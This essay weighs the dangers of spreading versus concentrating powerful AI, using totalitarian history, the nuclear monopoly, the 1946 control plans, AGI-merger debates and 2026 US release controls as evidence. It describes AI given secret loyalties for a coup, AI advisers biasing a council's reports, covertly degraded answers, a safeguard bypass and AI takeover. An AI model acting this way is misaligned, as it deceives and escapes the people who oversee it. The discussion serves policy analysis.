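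Rulers without checks also cause disasters by mistake. Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* gives Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Mao's Great Leap Forward as examples. In Sonin's account, such decisions happen when a leader miscalculates and institutions keep better-informed people from preventing the mistake. Mao meant the Great Leap Forward to make China richer, but tens of millions of people starved during it.

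These are some of the worst governments in history, and most dictatorships have killed far fewer people. But with a singleton, the world might get only one draw from the range of possible rulers, and the people most willing to seize that much power are unlikely to be the kindest.

### Could a totalitarian regime last?

The worst totalitarian regimes did not last long. In a post on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan pointed out that Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that life in China became more normal after Mao died. He asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world has just been lucky.

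Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their belief in the regime. Without freer countries, it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative.

Suppose each ruler governs for 25 years and each successor has a 30 per cent chance of dismantling the system. Over a thousand years there would be about 40 successions, and the regime would have less than a one in a million chance of surviving them all. If medicine let each ruler govern for 250 years, there would be only about four successions, and the regime's chance of survival would rise to 24 per cent.

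An AI system might free a dictatorship from the problem of succession altogether. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently. If machines also did all the work and fighting, strikes would not hurt the government and an uprising would have little force.

One danger is lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions becomes impossible to change. Lock-in can be a disaster even if the values aren't cruel. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Most Romans accepted slavery, and a single Roman power ruling the world might have enforced it forever while believing that it governed well.

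Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand (Econlib (2008)). He called this a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could persuade people to accept the world government that would make totalitarianism possible.

In a reply to the 2005 post, a reader named Herb Kahler argued that a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. That would remove one common excuse, but a government can also blame supposed enemies at home, as Stalin and the Khmer Rouge did.

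### A coup without soldiers

A would-be dictator has always needed help from people who might refuse. Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is only about 12 per cent. If twenty copies of the same AI model replaced them, the copies would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance might be close to 90 per cent. Such uniform behaviour could also protect a democracy, because if a developer had reliably trained the model to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse.

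80,000 Hours describes several ways in which someone could gain control of enough military AI for a coup:

- A government could train the systems to obey its leader instead of the law.
- A developer could give them a secret loyalty to one person or a small group. They would behave normally until that person needed them. If they also helped to build the next generation of AI, they might pass the loyalty on.
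- A company or country with much better hacking tools than anybody else could take over many systems at once, or disable them.

Armed forces will probably be cautious about giving machines this much power, but they may be less careful if they fear losing a war. A coup might not need many machines, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

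Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. That record is reassuring about the near future, but less so about a time when machines do much of the fighting, because it comes from armies made up of people. Even a successful coup would give the plotters only one country, and to form a singleton they would still have to overcome all the others.

### Getting far enough ahead

A company or country might also gain control by becoming much richer and more capable than everyone else. 80,000 Hours thinks this could start with AI that does AI research. The first developer with such AI could use it to build better AI, which would do the research even faster.

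How much a lead matters depends on how fast the technology improves. If AI capability doubled every year, a developer three months ahead would be about 19 per cent more capable than its nearest rival. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it eight times as capable. The rival would reach any given level three months later in both cases, but the leader could do far more damage in that time if capability doubled monthly.

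Wealth would take longer to concentrate. If a country that produced a quarter of the world's output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would produce 99 per cent after about 25 years. A company that started with 1 per cent would need about 40 years. Other countries would have that time to copy the technology, tax it, steal it or go to war over it, so such extreme concentration seems unlikely unless the leader could keep its methods secret for decades.

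A government might stop serving its citizens if AI companies paid most of the taxes. At present it has a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because they work and pay taxes, but that reason would disappear. Elections would still give officials a reason to care about voters, as long as voters could tell what was happening.

### Capturing the authority

A small group could also gain control of an organisation that others set up for their own safety. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented story in which the US government puts all American AI development under a council. The leading company gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

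Within a few years, the company's AI drafts most of the council's proposals and evaluates the alternatives, so the executives don't need to seize control openly, though they could. When the president tries to block a merger, economic models predict a collapse and the proposal is dropped. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers tell them it is in the national interest.

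The story is deliberately simplified, but this kind of dependence is plausible. Council members can outvote a company with three seats, but would find it much harder to notice a bias in every report they read. The same could happen to an international authority if one country or company supplied most of its technology. Rules requiring independent advice would help only if somebody outside the leading company had AI good enough to check its work.

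### How concentrated is AI in 2026?

AI computing power is more concentrated by country than income or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of it is in the United States. The United States has about 41 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads and, according to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income.

Control of the best models is less concentrated. The leading companies' models score about the same, and open-weight models follow within months, so no company has a decisive lead in publicly available models. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released, so one company might have a larger lead in private.

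Counting companies may overstate how many independent actors there are. A government with most of the world's AI computing power on its territory might be able to take over several competing companies at once. These companies can now refuse its requests, go to court or appeal to the public, but they might have less freedom in a war.

Computing power could also matter more in future. Chinese developers have kept close to American ones partly by learning from others' discoveries. If AI did most of the research, a country with more chips could run more artificial researchers. The United States could run about seven times as many as China if both had equally efficient AI and devoted the same share of their chips to research. The current gap of a few months might then widen.

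### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives the size of its arsenal:

| Year | Warheads | Total explosive power, in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The whole US nuclear arsenal of 1949 had less than a third of the power of the bomb tested in Castle Bravo in 1954. It was also hard to use. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry the bombs, and a crew of 39 needed almost two days to assemble each bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, no crew hit its target.

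The United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give it decisive power. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. American planners also thought that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe within months.

The monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits. He did blockade West Berlin in June 1948, but his forces mostly left the airlift alone, even though jamming radar would have been enough to do it serious harm. He ended the blockade in 1949 without getting what he wanted. However, there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders were thinking about American nuclear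 weapons when making decisions about Berlin.

Holloway argues that the bomb also made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he was afraid of looking weak. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, and the talks failed. Stalin had already told his scientists to build a bomb because "it will remove the great danger from us". They tested one several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

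President Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. The closest he came was during the Berlin crisis, when he sent Europe B-29 bombers that had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The military historian Gentile shows that leaders who favoured a preventive war were often cryptic about it, because Americans believed their country should never strike first.

This record is encouraging about a democracy with a small arsenal and a public tired of war. It is much weaker evidence of how a dictator with an overwhelming advantage would behave, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly of his own.

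An actor with a temporary lead is also tempted to act before losing it. Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the arguments for and against preventive war. One argument in favour was that American nuclear superiority would never again be so great. A company or government that expected rivals to match its AI within months could reason the same way, and would have much less time to think it over.

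### What might keep power spread out

Rivals usually catch up. The Soviet Union took four years to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, even though the Second World War had devastated the country. AI developers now catch up with each other in months. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI research may not speed up enough to give anyone a lasting lead, and that competition may keep making better models available to everyone.

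Large projects also depend on many people. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. Any of them can resign, leak information or refuse to take part. This check on leaders is strong today, but it is the one that AI is most likely to weaken, because a company that uses AI to save on wages also has fewer staff to persuade.

Most powerful people would also lose if one small group took over. Generals, judges, billionaires and rival companies have reasons to resist, and together they have far more resources than any single plotter. But they have to notice the attempt in time and agree on what to do. Some of their remedies could also make it easier for a different group to seize power. Giving officials more control over AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a company to take over but may make it easier for the officials.

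A plotter might also fear the AI. Someone unsure that the systems will stay loyal has a good reason not to give them an army. This would deter a careful plotter more than a reckless one. If the reckless plotter's systems turned out to be disloyal, the AI could end up holding the power instead.

### A few holders can still start a war

A handful of actors can check one another, but the subjects of a singleton cannot check their ruler. By the mid-1950s the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all understood that a nuclear war would be unacceptable, and each knew that the others did too. Holloway thinks hydrogen bomb tests did much to convince them. Khrushchev felt "encouraged" after meeting Western leaders at Geneva in 1955, because his enemies probably feared the Soviet Union as much as it feared them.

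But this understanding had taken ten years to reach, and some leaders had been moving in the other direction. In February 1953 President Eisenhower told his advisers that the United States should consider using tactical nuclear weapons in Korea. The next month he said that the taboo on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Even after Geneva, the understanding did not prevent the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

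If each actor has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, going from nine actors to two cuts the risk over a century from 59 to 18 per cent. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is still unacceptably high to most people. The reduction would disappear if the struggle to be among the last two made each remaining actor four or five times as dangerous.

Limiting the power to a few holders does not necessarily protect everyone else. Two governments that are afraid to attack each other may still threaten weaker countries, or agree to divide the world between them. Their rivalry gives the rest of humanity some protection only while each gains something by opposing the other's abuses.

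A single ruler would end both the unilateralist's curse and the danger of war between rivals, but could still misjudge a risky act. In the earlier example, one decision-maker wrongly approved a harmful act 16 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a majority vote among five. Over twenty such decisions, a lone ruler would have a 97 per cent chance of approving at least one harmful act, while the five voters would have a 47 per cent chance. Nobody outside could veto the act, and a bad enough one would leave no survivors to learn from it.

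## Which danger is greater, and can both be reduced at once?

Somebody may use a catastrophic capability if it spreads, but if a few actors keep it to themselves, they may abuse it and never give it up. Comparing these dangers fairly requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is under each arrangement, how much harm it would do, and whether people could recover.

Which danger is greater can depend mainly on whether humanity could recover from it. Suppose that spreading dangerous capabilities widely brings a 10 per cent chance this century of a pandemic that kills 15 per cent of humanity, while concentrating them in a few hands brings a 1 per cent chance of a permanent world dictatorship. The pandemic risk amounts to about 120 million expected deaths. The dictatorship might kill fewer people this century, but everyone born afterwards would live under it. Someone who cares about future generations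 as much as the present one could reasonably fear the dictatorship more. The comparison would change if the pathogen could kill everyone, because extinction is also permanent.

It is also fairer to compare how safe each arrangement would be once its AI reached a given level of ability, because comparing them on the same date is misleading. Suppose one merged AI project would reach a dangerous level in two years, and five separate projects would take three. After two years the merged project would look riskier simply because its AI was more capable. The five projects would have an extra year to prepare before reaching that level, but there would then be five projects to keep safe instead of one.

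### What the answer depends on

People who disagree about spread and concentration usually disagree about at least one of these assumptions:

- **The offence–defence balance.** If defences stop nearly every attack, there is little reason to accept the dangers of concentration. If one cheap attack could kill billions, even a bad ruler might be the smaller danger.
- **The chance of losing control of AI.** If each of five developers independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. If they all use the same methods and so succeed or fail together, it stays close to 2 per cent.
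- **The character of the few.** An elected government that obeys its courts is a much safer holder than a dictator, but its successors may be worse.
- **How long exclusivity can last.** A restriction may delay the spread by only a few months, while the officials who enforce it keep their new powers for decades.

### One Western AI project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this kind of comparison to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. It considers what would happen if the US government merged the leading Western AGI projects or shut down all but one.

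A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. Forethought thinks this benefit might be small. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several projects down without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

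The effect of merging American AI projects on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large government project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop and wait.

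A merged project would have more power than any of the separate ones. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to everybody else. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can give more time to one project than to each of five. The law could require the project to sell access and stay out of politics, but a powerful enough project might ignore the law. Companies that compete have to offer good access or lose their customers, and that pressure doesn't depend on a law that officials could repeal.

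A merger could make theft harder, since there would be fewer systems to guard and the government could provide its best security. But the merged project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought therefore expects a merger to protect better against criminals and small states than against China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question "very unclear". It is more confident that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

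### What if AI takeover is the larger risk?

Forethought's researchers put the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, at under 10 per cent. Critics say the conclusion depends on this low figure. A project's leaders can become dictators only if they stay in control of their AI, and the critics think they may well lose that control. They compare each independent project to another draw from Bostrom's urn, where one bad draw could be catastrophic. They also doubt that a government could protect several projects as well as one, since a thief needs to break into only the weakest.

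Some invented numbers show how much the disagreement matters. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship with several projects and a 10 per cent chance with one. The merger is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an AI takeover enough to make up for those eight percentage points:

| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Reduction needed if dictatorship is as bad as takeover | Reduction needed if dictatorship is half as bad |
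|---|---|---|
| 5% | impossible | by 80% |
| 10% | by 80% | by 40% |
| 20% | by 40% | by 20% |
| 40% | by 20% | by 10% |

Someone who starts from 5 per cent will probably oppose the merger, and someone who starts from 40 per cent may support it, even if they agree about everything else.

But a high estimate of takeover risk supports the merger only if the merger would reduce that risk. Forethought doubts that it would reduce it much, because it expects a merger to intensify the race with China. Having several projects also makes it more likely that one will discover a reliable way to control AI and share it, though this would help only if the others adopted the method in time.

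Nobody knows whether a merger would speed up or slow down AI development. Pooled computing power would speed it up, but some critics think bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down far more. They count this as an advantage because safety researchers would have more time.

### Could cheap weapons justify concentration?

Some people who study AI proliferation accept concentrated power because they think survival requires it. They expect advanced AI to make it cheap to design weapons that are too expensive to defend against, and they doubt that deterrence or policing could stop thousands of people from using them. They conclude that the first governments to build such AI should stop everyone else from building it without supervision, which would require those governments to stay much stronger than everyone else.

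Supporters of this view add that life under those governments might be quite good. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, a ruler could double everyone's present income by giving away 2 per cent of output, which even a very selfish ruler might do.

But rulers can be dangerous for reasons other than selfishness. The totalitarian governments that Caplan describes would not have tolerated dissidents even if they had been richer. A generous ruler could also change their mind or have a cruel successor.

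The argument also holds only if cheap weapons with no adequate defence are possible, which nobody has shown. If they are impossible, humanity would have accepted a permanent ruler for nothing. Supporters can reply that it is safer to restrict first, because nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release. But people may be equally unable to take back power from a ruler who controls the only advanced AI, so irreversibility is a reason to be careful about both releasing models and concentrating power.

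If such a weapon turned out to be possible, concentrating power would be much easier to defend. Even then, a government might need to control only the few materials or models that the weapon requires, not newspapers, courts and elections.

### Is open access a safeguard?

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that restricting access to AI makes it less safe. "Safety is error correction," he writes, and people correct more errors when more people can look for them. Medicine and aviation became safer because researchers could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

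Konwinski also objects to companies governing a technology that everyone will depend on. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy under which users who seemed to be training a competing system could get worse answers from its AI without being told. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

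Error correction works well when society can survive the errors. After an air crash, investigators can publish the cause and engineers can change the next aircraft. But if the first serious error released a pathogen that killed a billion people, the lesson would come too late. Open access is therefore a better safeguard against ordinary faults, hidden biases and secret loyalties than against a model that gives its users the power to cause a catastrophe.

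Outsiders can also look for faults in a model without everyone having a copy. A developer could let several hundred independent researchers examine it on secure machines. Konwinski, who does not want openness at all costs, proposes something partly similar, a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions the computing power and models they need to work on the most advanced AI. He admits that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, so those companies might still build the most dangerous models first.

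### Sharing control without spreading the capability

Spreading control over a capability gives more actors the power to stop its use without letting more of them use it alone, as spreading the capability itself would. If ten countries each have a weapon, any one of them can use it. If they jointly own a single weapon that works only when six of them agree, all ten have a say in its use, but none can use it alone.

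Suppose each of ten countries would wrongly agree to use the weapon 5 per cent of the time and would correctly agree to a justified use 80 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the number of countries that must agree makes an enormous difference:

| Countries that must agree | Chance of a wrongful use | Chance of approving a justified use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1.2% | nearly 100% |
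| 6 | about 1 in 360,000 | 97% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 11% |

Requiring six of the ten countries to agree prevents nearly all wrongful uses and hardly any justified ones. Requiring all ten to agree would leave the group unable to act. The tiny probabilities of error are too optimistic, because a single false report could mislead all ten countries at once, but requiring a moderate majority would still be much safer than letting any one country act alone.

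Shared control also has to be physically hard to bypass. Around 1960, launching an American Thor missile from Britain took two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American officer. If either country could have made the other's key, shared control would have depended only on its promise not to launch alone.

Reducing both dangers at once is harder with AI models, because a copied model works as well as the original. A company can keep a model on its own computers and let millions of people use it, so that many people benefit while the company controls the safeguards. Several organisations could also each hold part of the key needed to run the model. But a single stolen copy that runs without the key or the safeguards would defeat both measures.

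### The plans of 1946

Governments came closest to sharing control of a catastrophic capability in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, led a committee on international control. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the committee's work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer strongly influenced the board's ideas.

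The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 rejected a ban that relied on inspections alone. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. And rival governments with such plants would always be tempted to cheat.

The board instead divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. A new Atomic Development Authority, belonging to all countries, would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work themselves, such as medical research with radioactive materials.

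Under this plan, inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules. The Authority would also do its own research, so its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.

The board also planned for betrayal. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a monopoly. Other countries would see the seizure as an obvious warning and could respond before that government had made many bombs.

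President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan, announced on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because no scheme could work without the Soviet Union.

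Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs and scientists who knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed without a reliable way to see what was happening inside the Soviet Union.

Voting was another obstacle, because the Soviet government expected America's friends to outnumber its own in any international body. Giving up the veto would have looked like giving control to its rivals. Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's demands on punishment made a Soviet refusal more likely. A milder plan might have failed anyway, since Stalin was already building a bomb and did not want foreigners inspecting his country.

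Actors may find it easier to agree on sharing AI before any of them has a decisive lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if progress became fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI would determine what happened next. That project might choose to share power, but nobody could force it to.

### Joint projects and divided authority

Several countries could build advanced AI together in a joint project, but the host might take it over. The 1946 plan proposed spreading the plants across countries to address this risk, and partners in an AI project could do the same with data centres. Each partner would need enough computing power to continue without one that cheated. This would protect the partners from the host, but it would also leave several countries with most of what they need to build advanced AI alone.

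Each partner also gives thieves another place to copy the model from. The partners could reduce this risk by keeping the model with one host and giving the other partners a veto over its use, but that brings back the problem of the host.

Forethought describes two less ambitious designs. In one, a central project would do only the basic training and safety testing. Private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them, so the project would have less direct influence over the economy. In the other, several projects would continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That body would not own any AI, though it could still favour one company by approving its requests faster.

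Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would stop the leader from getting too far ahead, but it works by spreading capabilities, so it is a good remedy only while those slightly older models are not dangerous.

Authority can also be divided within one state or firm. At an American missile base, two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president can order a launch alone. The two-officer rule therefore protects the country from a rogue officer but not from a rogue president. An AI company could similarly require its security chief, its board and an outside auditor to agree before anyone copied a dangerous model or removed its safeguards. This would restrain the chief executive only if the chief executive could not dismiss the people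 who refused.

Staged release lets a developer widen access gradually. Anthropic first offered its Mythos AI to a select group, then later released Fable, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, for general use (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This approach gives defenders time to prepare, but it also gives power to whoever chooses who gets access first.

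### American control of AI releases in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to take part in that choice. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to select.

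The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. According to Just Security, the administration could lawfully have created one only under an existing law or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released that week. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

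The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

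On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then OpenAI had also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It released the model more widely only after the government approved.

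The controls limited access to Fable and Mythos for a while, but it is much less clear that they limited a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable became unavailable, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The dispute did lead to a better safeguard, which blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time.

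Such controls may also lose their effect quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that excessive controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology.

The same events gave a few officials a great deal of discretion. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". One of the rules the Commerce Department cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the department applied it to foreigners from every country. The department also treated using a model as receiving an export, although a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights.

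In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that developers can no longer treat the government's requests as voluntary. He suggests that a president could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while a competitor releases its own. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, and Conner does not claim that either has happened. But the public would have trouble finding out if they did, because the administration did not publish the framework it finished in August.

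In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

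Many of the critics still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects mainly that the government has no trusted way to assess the risks and no proportionate remedies.

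Most of the proposed reforms would divide control over restrictions without giving more people access to the restricted models. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review them. Conner wants the government to disclose its restrictions, courts to review them, and perhaps Congress to have the power to override them.

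These checks would take time, which matters if a model is already helping attackers. A government could act at once and seek approval afterwards. Each order would expire after two weeks unless a court renewed it. Under that rule, the controls on Fable would have needed a court's approval for their last four days.
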